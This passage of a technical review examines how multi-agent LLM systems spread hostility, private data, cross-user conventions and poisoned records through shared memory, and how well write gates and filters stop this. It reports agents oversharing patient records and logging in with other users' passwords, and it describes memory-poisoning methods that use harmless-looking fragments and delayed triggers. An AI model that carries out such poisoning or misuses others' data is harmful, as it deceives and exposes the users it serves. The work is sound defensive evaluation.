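The write gate reduced the mean shift more than any other single control, from 0.130 to 0.031. Summary rewriting reduced it only to 0.081, as one would expect when agents can still read the raw messages.

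The gate and the summary rewriter together reached 0.011. That extra improvement is a little surprising, because if the gate had cleaned every hostile message before the summariser read it, few summaries should have scored above 0.5 and the rewriter should have had little to rewrite. Perhaps the summariser still worked from raw messages in the gate-only runs. The gate in that condition is described only as acting before messages enter the transcript.

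DPO roughly halved the mean shift wherever it was added, from 0.130 to 0.061 alone, from 0.081 to 0.041 with summary rewriting, and from 0.031 to 0.016 with the write gate. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model's tendency to match a hostile tone is a separate cause that multiplies any hostility left in the shared state. The pattern is consistent with that, but the evidence is weakest where the state is already clean. With both state controls in place, DPO lowered the shift by 0.005, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.005 if the two errors are independent.

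According to an appendix, the full system "strictly dominates" the alternatives, but the main text limits this claim to the practical toxicity measures. The narrower claim matches the averages, but the two state controls without DPO have the lowest SPG, only 0.0002 below the full system's. That difference is far too small to be meaningful. For someone who can't retrain the model, the two state controls provide nearly all of the measured benefit.

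### A clean final message after hostile ones

The output filter cut the final reply's toxicity by 83%, from 0.121 to 0.020, but it cut the mean shift, which also counts the replies of B and C, by only about half. Measuring only the final reply would therefore overstate how well the filter worked across the whole discussion.

The earlier replies account for the difference. If the neutral runs averaged close to zero, as they did on gpt-4o-mini, the three later replies in a hostile run had a total toxicity of about 3 × 0.0608 = 0.182. D's reply contributed 0.020 of that, so B and C averaged 0.081, four times as much as D. The same calculation without any control gives an average of 0.135 for B and C. The filter therefore removed about 40% of the toxicity from B's and C's replies in the middle of the discussion and 83% from D's reply at the end.

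A discussion can also cool down without a filter, as it did when gpt-4o-mini agents read only the message they were answering. The last message is a poor measure of any defence for agents that share state, because a fifth agent joining the thread may read the earlier messages from B and C.

In five of the nine conditions in the Llama table, the final reply's toxicity and the mean shift differ by no more than 0.0005. These are different quantities, with standard errors of 0.003 to 0.013 in those rows, so such close agreement would be an unusual coincidence. The paper doesn't discuss it.

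### Two accounts of the output filter

According to the list of conditions, the output filter saves a placeholder instead of each hostile message, which makes it a write gate that redacts. But the explanation in a later appendix for why the mean shift stayed high is that the filter "operates on terminal generations" and that suppressing only the final turn does not undo the earlier exposure. If that is right, the filter did not replace the messages of B and C.

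The results can be compared with what each version of the filter should have produced.

| How the filter might have worked | What should follow | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Saves placeholders; scores come from the saved messages | 95th percentile no higher than 0.5 | 0.651, so this is ruled out |
| Saves placeholders; scores come from replies before filtering | Later agents never read a message scoring above 0.5, as with a redacting write gate | Not ruled out |
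| Changes only D's reply | B and C reply as they did with no control, for a mean shift of about 0.097 | 0.061, which is a poor fit |
| Hides hostile replies from the user; agents read the originals | Scores before filtering match the runs with no control; scores after filtering never exceed 0.5 | Neither is the case |

The 0.097 comes from adding the scores of the two earlier replies in the runs with no control (2 × 0.135) to D's filtered score of 0.020 and dividing by three. Random variation might explain the gap between this and 0.061 if the two conditions used different random seeds. If they used the same seeds, B and C should have written the same messages in both conditions, and the gap would be much harder to explain.

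Only the second row fits easily, and in that case the "output filter" was a write gate. The experiment would then have compared storing a placeholder with storing a rewritten message. On gpt-4o-mini, these were the two best controls tested and gave almost the same results. On Llama, the mean shift was 0.061 with placeholders and 0.031 with rewritten messages, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The paper doesn't explain why placeholders should work so much worse on Llama than on gpt-4o-mini.

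The comparison gives reasonable evidence that rewriting messages before storage reduces later hostility on a second model, and that the last reply can score low even when earlier replies scored much higher. It doesn't establish that filtering outputs is worse than gating writes. A direct test would use the same filter, threshold and placeholder in every run. Half the runs would save the placeholder, and the other half would save the original and show the placeholder only to the user. Scoring every reply before filtering would then show how much the saved copy affects later replies.

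### Why SPG says little here

SPG is the extra toxicity of replies written by agents that had a clean-scoring summary. With no control, it was 0.0149 on Llama, less than two standard errors above zero, so it is not certain that laundering happened on this model. Wang and colleagues say the output filter left SPG unchanged, at 0.0143. If the errors in the two conditions are independent, the difference between the two SPG values has a standard error of about 0.009. The filter could therefore have eliminated SPG or doubled it and still plausibly produced these results.

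One SPG difference is larger than its error, with the output filter's value 0.013, or about three standard errors, above that of the two state controls. But it is unclear what that filter did, so we can't conclude much from this about output filters in general.

A further problem is that SPG with no control is only about a ninth of the mean shift. The two measures should agree when every summary scores below 0.5, so the most hostile Llama replies must have followed summaries that scored 0.5 or more. Let $e$ be the share of hostile-run replies that followed such a summary. Even if every one of those replies had the maximum score of 1,

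$$e \ge \frac{0.1302 - 0.0149}{1 - 0.0149} \approx 0.117$$

So at least 12% of these replies came after a summary that an ordinary check would have flagged. The paper attributes Llama's low SPG to stronger safety training, but this arithmetic suggests that Llama's summaries also kept more openly hostile language. An early version of the Llama summariser repeated its whole prompt, including the new message, instead of summarising. Wang and colleagues report fixing this, but give no summary scores for Llama to show how well the fix worked.

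The same reasoning undermines the result for summary rewriting. After rewriting, nearly all summaries should pass, and SPG should be close to the mean shift of 0.081, but the reported SPG is 0.003. If both figures are right, at least 7.8% of the replies must have followed summaries that still scored 0.5 or more after rewriting. The rewriter may have failed often, or the calculation may have used the scores from before rewriting. Either way, an SPG of 0.003 does not show that rewriting finished summaries closes the hidden route on Llama.

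### Private data in messages and shared memory

*AgentLeak* avoids the confusion over the output filter because it records each channel separately. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a scheduling agent that returned an ordinary appointment confirmation after sending the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. Checking the confirmation would not have revealed the leak.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task comes with a set of private fields (typically 29) and a list of those it requires (typically three). Two specialists in the relevant domain judged which fields were necessary. Half the tasks involve no attack, and the rest include a weak or a strong one.

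Five models from 2024 attempted every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. A channel leaks if it contains any field outside the permitted list, even paraphrased. The detector looks for planted marker strings, then for patterns such as card numbers, and finally uses a small language model to recognise reworded facts. On test passages it found 93% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the clean passages.

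| Where the private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |
| Any of these three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

The two-agent runs leaked less often than the single-agent runs in their final outputs, but more often across all three channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the coordinator's more structured prompt may explain part of the difference in final outputs.

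In 2,076 runs, or 41.7% of the total, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked. The paper's abstract describes 41.7% as the share of violations that output checks miss, but it is the share of all runs, including those with no leak. An output check would have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked somewhere.

A model's leak rate in its outputs poorly predicted its leak rate in internal messages. GPT-4o leaked in 17.2% of outputs and 76.8% of internal messages, while GPT-4o-mini leaked in 41.2% and 75.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates for both, at 3.3% and 28.1%.

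Every run that leaked through shared memory also leaked through a message or the final output. In this two-agent setup, a perfect check on messages would have identified almost every leaking run. A memory check still matters because a stored record can reach agents that never received the message.

### Filtering the output or intercepting the messages

On a smaller set of tasks without attacks, an output sanitiser cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1%. It could not reduce internal leaks, which stayed at 31%, because it changes the output after the agents have exchanged their messages. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, cut output leaks to 6% and left internal leaks at 30%. Instructions telling the agents to protect privacy cut output leaks to 19% and internal leaks only to 29%.

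El Yagoubi and colleagues then built an interceptor that applies the same kind of redaction to messages between agents and to memory writes, where it acts as a write gate. On 120 tasks, with and without attacks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while leaks in final outputs stayed at about 8%. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required agents to share data that the interceptor removed.

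This is better evidence than the Llama comparison that a filter's position matters, because it is clear which text each control changed. However, the sanitiser and the interceptor ran on different sets of tasks, so their results can't be compared directly. The interceptor also had the advantage of a list of private fields and a list of permitted ones for each task, which few real systems have and which a gate for hostility or false claims would lack.

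A leak in *AgentLeak* usually means that one agent gave another more information than the task required. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this from disclosure to an outsider and say that their benchmark mainly measures oversharing between agents. Someone who trusts all the agents and secures the logs might reasonably accept some oversharing, but it may still violate data protection rules that require organisations to share no more than necessary.

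The exact rates also deserve some caution. In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks, between 28% and 35% of runs leaked through messages. The paper attributes the main study's higher rate of 68.8% to its attacks, but the main study's tasks without attacks leaked through messages in 69.3% of runs. The difference between the two tests must come from something else, such as the choice of tasks or the software. The 69.3% rate also means that most of this leakage needed no attacker.

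On the project's web page, El Yagoubi and colleagues list results for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which do not appear in the paper, and give different figures for the other models. Yet the averages are the same as the paper's, at 68.8% for messages and 27.2% for outputs. Two different sets of results are very unlikely to produce the same two averages, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong. Both tables show far more leakage in messages than in outputs, and that ordering is safer to rely on than any single percentage.

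A gate for private data also has to recognise it in whatever form the agents use. Of the 226 leaks that the paper sorts by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as a sentence about diabetes treatment in place of a diagnosis code. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), which uses the same seven channels as *AgentLeak*, treats messages between agents as free text, where values are often paraphrased. It treats shared memory as structured data, with each value in its own field. A write gate could check those fields by name, but if the memory held a running summary, the gate would have to recognise paraphrases, just as a check on messages would.

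Evaluations of newer defences do not always cover leaks through shared memory. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for groups of agents, used *AgentLeak* to measure leaks in final outputs, agent messages, and tool inputs and outputs, but not in shared memory.

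## Contamination without an attacker when users share one agent

The gates tested so far screened for insults or private data. A record with neither can still cause harm if it was correct for the person who asked for it but the agent applies it to someone else, a problem Yang and colleagues studied in April 2026. For example, a user might ask how many patients a hospital admitted last year and explain that she means the past 12 months. The agent answers correctly and saves the exchange. When a colleague later asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent reuses the 12-month definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

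This has been called *unintentional cross-user contamination*. There is no attacker, so a defence that looks for malicious text has nothing to find. Scoring each record for trust, as other researchers have done on a clinical agent, would not obviously help either, because the first user was honest and the record is accurate. The record doesn't specify which people and tasks the rule applies to.

### Three kinds of contamination

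Yang and colleagues sort the cases by what the borrowed rule changes. In *semantic contamination*, the rule changes how the agent interprets a request, such as what it takes "last year" to mean.

In *transformation contamination*, information kept from one user's session changes how the agent processes or presents a result for another user. For example, one user wanted the agent to report a patient's hospital visits only as "zero" or "nonzero", for a dashboard. Another user later asked how many visits a different patient had made. The correct answer was 1, but the agent replied "nonzero".

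In *procedural contamination*, one user's rule changes the method the agent uses for another user. One user asked for the three most frequent medical procedures and told the agent to count each patient only once per procedure. A later user wanted every occurrence counted, but the agent's ranking still counted each patient once.

These types overlap. The sanitiser's instructions classify counting only unique items as a transformation, but the results list the patient-counting rule as procedural. Differences between the types therefore depend partly on how Yang and colleagues classified borderline rules.

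### How the test works

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions by hand, each reasonable for the person who introduced it. They used 25 of them with EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital records by writing and running database code. Of these, 11 were used with MIMIC-III and 14 with eICU, two collections of intensive-care records. EHRAgent's memory holds past cases, each with a question, some background knowledge and the code that answered it. For each new question, the program retrieves similar cases and the model uses them as examples.

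The other nine conventions were given to an agent in MURMUR, a framework that simulates a Slack workspace. This agent reads the full history of its conversations with all users. A user states each convention in a four-turn dialogue, and the agent confirms it.

Each convention had up to three later tasks, all of which the agent could complete correctly without the convention in its memory. Yang and colleagues ran each pairing three times. Both agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from its replies. The test compares two replies to the same request:

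$$y^- = f(u, x, R(S_t, u, x)) \qquad y^+ = f(u, x, R(S_t^+, u, x))$$

Here $u$ is the later user and $x$ is their request. $S_t^+$ includes the first user's saved interaction, while $S_t$ does not. A run counts as contaminated if the saved interaction turns a correct result into a wrong one. For the clinical agent, Yang and colleagues checked answers against known correct ones. For Slack, GPT-4o judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the convention.

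The clinical memory held only five cases, four starting cases and one from the source interaction, and the program retrieved four of them. Yang and colleagues also chose later questions that resembled the source question, so the agent was almost certain to see the convention. The results therefore show what happens once an agent retrieves such a record. In a store with thousands of records, retrieval would be less certain and contamination probably rarer.

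The comparison also lacks a control that saves the source interaction without the added rule. $S_t$ omits the whole interaction, including its question and code, so the comparison cannot show how much of the damage comes from the rule itself. Some failures, especially those in which the agent's code crashed, may come from copying an unsuitable example.

### Results with and without the sanitiser

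Yang and colleagues' sanitiser, Sanitized Shared Interaction (SSI), rewrites a trace or refuses to store it. GPT-4o does the rewriting, using instructions that list typical clauses to remove, such as those that begin "for billing" or "for documentation". For clinical records, a fixed set of rules then removes any remnants.

The table gives the share of contaminated runs without SSI and then with it.

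| Setting | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| MURMUR, Slack | 83% → 7% or less | 20% → 7% or less | 67% → 7% or less | 57% → 6% |

SSI nearly eliminated contamination on Slack, where the shared state is ordinary conversation. Once the sanitiser had removed a rule from the messages, the agent had no other copy to follow. On the clinical agent, between a third and two fifths of runs still failed.

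The Slack result is less clearly a success than it looks, because some of the conventions are worded as rules for everyone. One begins "In our workspace" and reserves the #general channel for official announcements. The later user asks the agent to post a survey in the busiest channel, which is #general. The agent posts it in #random instead, and the test counts this as contamination. But if the rule does apply to the whole workspace, the agent was right to follow it, and a sanitiser that deletes the rule removes something useful. Neither the agent nor the sanitiser can determine from the text whether the first user had the authority to set such a rule.

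Some of the contamination on Slack is also mild. In one case, a user who wanted a plain summary got one ending with an "Action item" line. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformation rules caused few failures on Slack because formatting preferences rarely make a text message incorrect.

SSI also had an advantage that it would lack in practice, because all five transformation conventions in the MIMIC-III test matched examples in its instructions of rules to remove. These examples include rounding, date-only output, amounts in thousands of dollars, keeping only the first few items and "zero/nonzero" labels. SSI might do worse with conventions unlike these. Even with this help, 47% of the MIMIC-III transformation runs remained contaminated, so recognising the rule in the text was not enough to prevent contamination.

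The percentages come from small samples. The untreated rates are consistent with 59 contaminated runs out of 99 on MIMIC-III, 87 of 123 on eICU and 31 of 54 on Slack. Many of these runs repeat the same task or share a convention, so they are not independent. Six of the nine combinations of setting and type contain only three conventions, so one unusual convention could change a percentage a lot. The drop from 44% to 41% in the procedural result on MIMIC-III is a difference of one run out of 27.

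The untreated results imply 27 semantic runs on MIMIC-III and 33 procedural runs on eICU. The rates with SSI do not quite fit those totals, because no whole number out of 27 gives 28% and none out of 33 gives 50%. The number of runs must have changed between the two conditions, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why. They also do not report how often the sanitiser stored nothing, so readers cannot tell how much useful memory was lost.

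### Why the rule survives in saved code

A clinical record can contain the same rule twice, once in the user's words and once in the code that carried out the request. Suppose the original question was "Count this patient's visits, but report only zero or nonzero." SSI removes the second half of the question, but the saved code still converts every positive count to "nonzero". The record now looks like a correct general answer to a counting question. When another user asks for a count, the agent retrieves the record and copies the code.

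Yang and colleagues describe a similar case involving breathing rates. The first user asked how much a patient's rate had changed between the first and last measurements and wanted only the size of the change. SSI removed that preference from the question but left the code unchanged. A later user asked for the signed change, which was −1, and the agent answered 26.

The agent answered 26 because the saved code subtracted the lowest of all the measurements from the highest. The first user's preference alone would have given 1, the size of a change of −1, so the saved code would usually have been wrong for the first user too. This case therefore combines a rule applied outside its scope with an ordinary programming error that the agent saved as a good example. A gate that ran the code and checked its answer before saving it might have caught the error, but it would not catch a rule that was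 correct for the first user.

The paper is inconsistent about whether SSI was supposed to clean the code. In the description of the method, the sanitiser rewrites the question, the knowledge and the solution, and its instructions cover all three. In the analysis of failures, the solution code enters memory unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that cleaning the text around code is not enough, but it leaves open whether sanitisation would work if a model were told to repair the code and its repairs were checked.

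Yang and colleagues expect such repairs to work better for some rules than for others. A sanitiser could find and remove a rounding rule that is a single call to `ROUND`, or a definition of "recent" that is a single condition in a database query. Yang and colleagues argue that procedural rules are harder to remove because they can affect the order in which the code joins tables, the intermediate totals it calculates and the sequence of steps, so there may be no single line to delete.

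The breathing-rate code supports this argument, since fixing it means replacing the calculation. Another procedural example, the rule to count each patient once, doesn't support it, because the rule became `COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id)`, a single expression that a code check could easily find. The low success rate on procedural rules is also weak support, because the samples are small and SSI did not change the code in any of the three types. The difference between types may reflect how closely the agent copied each example.

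SSI cut transformation contamination to 7% on the hospital database eICU but only to 47% on MIMIC-III, another hospital database. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of MIMIC-III, which has 17 tables, with more than half of the queries combining at least three of them. They argue that new queries are harder to write there, so the agent has more reason to copy old ones. This is plausible, but the two databases also had different conventions, which may explain part of the difference.

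They also suggest saving a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code each time. This would avoid having to find every trace of a rule in old code, but it would lose much of the benefit of saving a solution, particularly on a complicated database. They did not test it. The same choice arises for assistants that save skills as reusable procedures.

### Wrong answers that look normal

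On eICU without SSI, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, and in the other 2% the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III, 59% were wrong answers. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler eICU database, where altered code is more likely to run and return something, and less likely to crash, than on MIMIC-III.

A crash shows the user that something went wrong, but a contaminated count of 40 looks just like a correct one, so an output filter has no basis for blocking it. Multiplying the published rates gives the share of all runs that ended in a silent wrong answer, which SSI reduced from about 69% to 28% on eICU and from about 35% to 24% on MIMIC-III. By this measure, the two databases had nearly the same risk with SSI.

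Checking whether the task succeeded can also miss cross-user errors. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and looked for cases where an agent serving one user logged in with another's password. In 29 runs, the agent used the wrong person's account and still passed AppWorld's official check, including one run in which it bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card.

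### Storing the rule with its owner

SSI prevents misuse by deleting the local rule, so the first user also loses it and has to explain "last year" again. The alternative is to keep the rule and record whom it belongs to. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, states a principle that covers both approaches: writing to shared memory may keep or narrow an item's scope but should never silently widen it.

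The AppWorld experiments show how much it can matter whether a record names its owner. In the stress test, So and colleagues replaced the user's password for one app in memory with another user's valid password. When no owner was named and a heading presented the passwords as the user's own records, seven agents used the wrong account in 80% to 94% of runs. The seven included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, so this weakness is not limited to models from 2024.

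So and colleagues then compared two versions of a note about an earlier login, identical except that only one named the person whose login it was. Misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs when the note included the name. Three of the seven models rarely misused either version, so most of the improvement came from the other four. The position of the name also mattered. A tag at the end of a record eliminated misuse by Grok 4.7, but Claude Sonnet 5 still misused the record in 28 of 35 runs, down from 31.

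The stress test does not show how often this happens in normal use. When agents retrieved notes from an ordinary shared store, another user's password was available for 84.7% of the apps they needed, but they rarely used it. Most misuse stopped when memory also contained the user's own password. Contamination with conventions may be harder to avoid. In the "last year" example, the later user has never stated a definition, so memory contains only the first user's.

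When So and colleagues wrongly listed the current user as the owner, much of the misuse came back. They recommend taking the owner's name from the login session, which the program already knows, and using names in addition to access controls. Access controls can act at several points. In the MemLeak experiments that Lin and colleagues describe, separate stores for each user, a search filter on ownership and an ownership check on the retrieved text each blocked disclosure through a shared search.

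Labelling preferences with their source does not always stop an agent from applying one user's preferences to another. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents retrieve other users' preferences, labelled them by source and told the agents that the current user's preferences had priority. In one failed task, the agent ordered a hot milk tea because another user had done so, although the current user's memory specified extra ice. Hu and colleagues confirmed errors of this kind in about 3.4% of the failed tasks in which other users' preferences were visible. The rate was 10.7% for Gemma 4-26B on coding tasks. They examined only failures and used a language model to find the cases, so these figures are not overall misuse rates.

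Their own system, ShareMem, uses write-time rewriting that keeps more information than SSI does. It replaces a user's specific choice with a reminder to look up the current user's preference. For example, a shared record might include an instruction to check what the user means by "last year", with each user's definition kept in a private store. On the coding tasks, ShareMem scored 1.3 to 7.6 points higher out of 100 than the version that shared everyone's preferences. The rewriting still depends on a model to identify which details are personal.

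*Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) describes MIXUA, which assigns each lesson to one of four audiences: everyone, one user, one agent, or one user working with one agent. Before writing to memory, MIXUA splits each interaction into reusable and protected material and sends the two parts to separate writers. The program lets protected material enter only its owner's memory, whatever the writer recommends. But this safeguard does not apply if the split mistakenly puts a personal rule in the reusable part.

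Wang, Unal and colleagues tested this with five simulated users and seven agents. Users stated their document preferences, such as a date format, only in the first round. In later rounds, agents with MIXUA followed up to 90% of those preferences. Agents with a single global memory followed 11%, the same as agents with no memory. This rose to 15% when the writer also saw the protected material. MIXUA's best version also completed more tasks in the final round than the basic global memory (89.8% against 85.5%), so keeping personal rules separate did not prevent agents from learning from each other. However, in 3.6% of checks on that version, one user's preference appeared in another user's memory.

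Neither ShareMem nor MIXUA has results on Yang and colleagues' 34 conventions, so their success rates can't be compared with SSI's. A test on the clinical agent would need to show whether the two systems keep a personal rule out of shared code as well as shared text.

### Bias from an evaluator

Besides conventions that start as something a user said, memory can pick up a preference from the evaluator that chooses which answers to save. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether an evaluator that favours long answers can make a later agent write longer ones, even though nobody asks that agent to.

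For each question, a first agent produced four candidate answers and the program saved the one with the highest score. One store used an evaluator with a preference for length, and the other used a neutral evaluator. A second agent then retrieved five saved answers and responded to new questions. Liu repeated the test with an evaluator that favoured references to authority, such as "studies show". The measure of contagion is

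$$\Gamma = W_1(\text{results with biased memory},\ \text{results with clean memory})$$

where $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one set of values would have to move to match the other. If the answers were 290 and 300 words long with clean memory and 300 and 310 with biased memory, the distance would be 10 words.

| Model and type of bias | Merged without loss | Merged by a language model |
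|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Chat, length | 13.18 | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, length | 0.00 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, length (one seed) | 0.00 | – |
| Authority, 15 controlled runs | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Storing the answers without losing any information produced the largest effect. Having a language model summarise them first reduced the effect by about 85%, probably because summaries are shorter. In memory laundering, by contrast, summarising removes the insults but can leave the hostility. Shortening the text removes a preference for length, but it may not remove a rule or an accusation, which can fit in one sentence.

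The paper's abstract also gives an authority effect of 11.45, but that figure comes from a single exploratory run, and Liu found no effect in any of the 15 controlled runs that followed. Summarising increased the density of authority phrases from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words, but the increase had no measurable effect on the later agent, so a trait can survive in memory without spreading.

The length result is also less certain than its confidence interval of 9.05 to 21.10 suggests. Liu defines the distance on evaluator scores, which run from 0 to 1, so it cannot exceed 1, yet the reported distance is 13.18. That figure may be a number of words, which would be a small change in answers of about 290 words. The saved answers differed by even less, averaging 298 words in the biased store and 290 in the clean one. Other parts of the paper give distances of 9.7 and 6.82 when every memory came from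 the biased evaluator, though the comparison should be much the same.

Liu interprets the exact zeros for the two other models as immunity, but they would be explained at least as well if the biased and neutral evaluators had saved the same answers, leaving the later agent no bias to pick up. Liu reports that all generation used temperature 0, and four candidates produced that way would be nearly identical. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the average lengths of the saved answers for each model, and the paper gives only one pair.

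Liu also mixed biased and clean memories. With length bias, the distance was 1.2 when 20% of the memories were biased and rose to 9.7 when all of them were. Liu reports no observed safe threshold, but the 1.2 figure has no error range, and this kind of distance is above zero whenever two sets of answers differ at all.

Rewriting the saved answers to remove the length bias worked fairly well, reducing the distance from 6.82 to 0.70. A write gate could do the same before storage, but its designer would have to specify which preference to look for. A single 298-word answer doesn't look biased, since the preference shows up only in the average of many answers.

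## Records that look harmless one at a time

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by spreading a harmful message over several records that each look ordinary. *MemPoison*, a benchmark published by Gao, Xia and colleagues in July 2026, tests how well write gates and other defences work against this. It covers memory poisoning, in which someone gets an agent to store false or harmful content that changes its behaviour later. The attacker can act only through a user's message, a tool result or a message from another agent, and cannot alter the model or open the database.

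The gates did best against single records that were openly harmful. Gao and colleagues conclude that write gates have structural blind spots for fragments that do harm only in combination and for records that take effect only in a later context. The argument is sound for fragments that match sentences an honest user might write. It is weaker for records that take effect later, because having a language model judge each write removed about three quarters of the corruption they caused.

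### Three levels of poisoning

The benchmark has 1,227 cases at three levels. The 353 L1 cases each contain one harmful record, such as a note that the company's production service has moved to an address the attacker controls.

The 253 L2 cases split the message into fragments. In three separate conversations, the attacker might say that the company has two deployment environments, that the newer one responds faster, and that the newer one has a certain address. An agent that later looks for the faster environment would combine the three notes and send its work to the attacker.

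The other 621 cases are at L3, where a single record takes effect only once a later condition is met. In the paper's example, a note contains an instruction to send a blind copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. The note has no effect until someone asks for that report.

Every case has background memory and a later task with one correct answer and one answer the attacker wants. The clean run stores only the background, and the poisoned run also stores the attacker's writes. For each task, the program retrieves three records and shows them to the model. The corruption rate is the share of poisoned runs in which the reply matches the attacker's answer.

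A program decides which answer a reply matches by comparing words. Two people checked 800 of its labels. Where they agreed, the program recognised all 193 corrupted replies, but it also labelled as corrupted 63 replies that both people found ambiguous. About a quarter of the replies it labelled as corrupted were therefore ambiguous, so the published rates are probably somewhat too high.

Gao and colleagues ran the benchmark on ten models. With no defence, corruption ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. They also compared three kinds of memory. Corruption averaged 67.9% when the program stored each item whole, 63.1% when it kept the items along with notes and a summary, and 56.6% when it split items into single facts. Splitting probably helped because the agent then often retrieved only part of the attacker's message.

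### What a gate can learn from one record

Suppose a write gate bases its decision only on the text of a record. An attacker stores "The newer environment responds faster", and on another day an engineer stores the same sentence because it is true. The gate receives the same input both times, so it has to treat both records the same way.

The argument extends to records that are similar but not identical. Let $P$ be the distribution of texts that attackers use as fragments and $Q$ the distribution of texts that honest users store. For any gate that sees only the text,

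$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no texts in common. If attackers choose each fragment as often as honest users would write it, the distance is 0, and the gate stops fragments at the same rate as it refuses honest notes. A better classifier cannot change this, because nothing in the text distinguishes the fragments from honest notes.

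Fragments do have one disadvantage for the attacker. If an attack needs all $n$ fragments and the gate refuses each with probability $f$, independently of the others, the gate stops the attack with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With three fragments and a refusal rate of 5%, the gate stops about 14% of attacks. To stop half of them, it would have to refuse about 21% of fragments and, in the worst case, the same share of honest notes. Some existing detectors already exceed that rate on harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), two model-based detectors flagged 42.8% of such sentences, while a check built from fixed rules flagged 1.5%.

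The limit applies only to gates that receive nothing but the record's text. The gates in *MemPoison* also received a label for the record's source and some view of the existing memory, though never the later task. When the third fragment arrives, the first two may already be in the store, so a gate could in principle detect the combined meaning of all three.

The *write-time consistency check* makes only limited use of this information. It compares a new record $x$ with each trusted record $m$ and computes a risk score:

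$$r(x, m) = \min(1,\ 0.45\,a + 0.35\,s + 0.20\,u)$$

Here $a$ measures how many words the two records share, $s$ measures whether they differ in details such as addresses, and $u$ measures whether the new record uses words such as "replace" or "switch". The gate refuses the record if the highest score exceeds 0.58.

If each part runs from 0 to 1, the formula explains much of the difference between L1 and L2. A direct announcement of a new address can have the full values for $s$ and $u$, which add up to 0.55, so even a small overlap in wording is enough for the gate to refuse it. A record with no conflicting detail and no update word, like the first two fragments in the deployment example, can score at most 0.45 and always passes. The third fragment introduces a new address, but if it contains no update word, the gate refuses it only when the word overlap is above about 0.51.

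An administrator announcing a real change of address would get the same high score as the attacker. The check therefore detects changes to what the agent already knows, whether or not they are attacks.

### Corruption rates under each defence

The table gives average corruption rates for the ten models. The *novelty filter* rejects records with unfamiliar words or addresses. *Source-weighted retrieval* stores everything but ranks records from less trusted sources lower when the agent searches. The combined defence uses both of these and the consistency check.

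| Defence | Overall | L1: one harmful record | L2: fragments | L3: later context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Source-weighted retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Novelty filter | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Input moderation | 30.8% | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Write-time consistency check | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
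| Language model judging each write | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combined defence | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Agents answered between 93% and 94% of the clean tasks correctly under every defence in the table. These scores don't measure how much useful memory the gates lose, because no new information arrives during a clean run, and the consistency check and the novelty filter admit the background records without testing them.

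Gao and colleagues show why this matters with a control that refuses every update. On tasks that depended on a legitimate update, the control reduced corruption to 3.7%, lower than any overall rate in the table, but agents answered only 2.2% of those tasks correctly. Since some corruption remained, a few replies probably match the attacker's answer even when no poisoned record is in memory.

#### Input moderation and memory sanitisation

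Gao and colleagues adapted input moderation and memory sanitisation from *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). Input moderation screens what comes in and blocks the write if it finds an attempt to manipulate memory. Memory sanitisation cleans the record the program is about to store, then decides whether to admit it. Corruption was 30.8% with input moderation and 27.3% with memory sanitisation, which might suggest that checking the record works slightly better than checking the input.

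However, the comparison is weak evidence about where to place a defence. In *MemPoison*, both defences run after the program has turned the message into a candidate record, so they act at nearly the same point. They also apply different tests, and one of the sanitiser's tests is whether a record would overwrite existing memory. The sanitiser can refuse records as well as clean them, so the result doesn't show how much the cleaning contributed.

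Many cases are variants of the same scenario, so Gao and colleagues also averaged the results with each family of related cases weighted equally. Input moderation then scored 27.7% and memory sanitisation 26.2%. On fragments, sanitisation scored higher, at 32.2% compared with 30.6% for moderation.

#### Why retrieval affects fragments most

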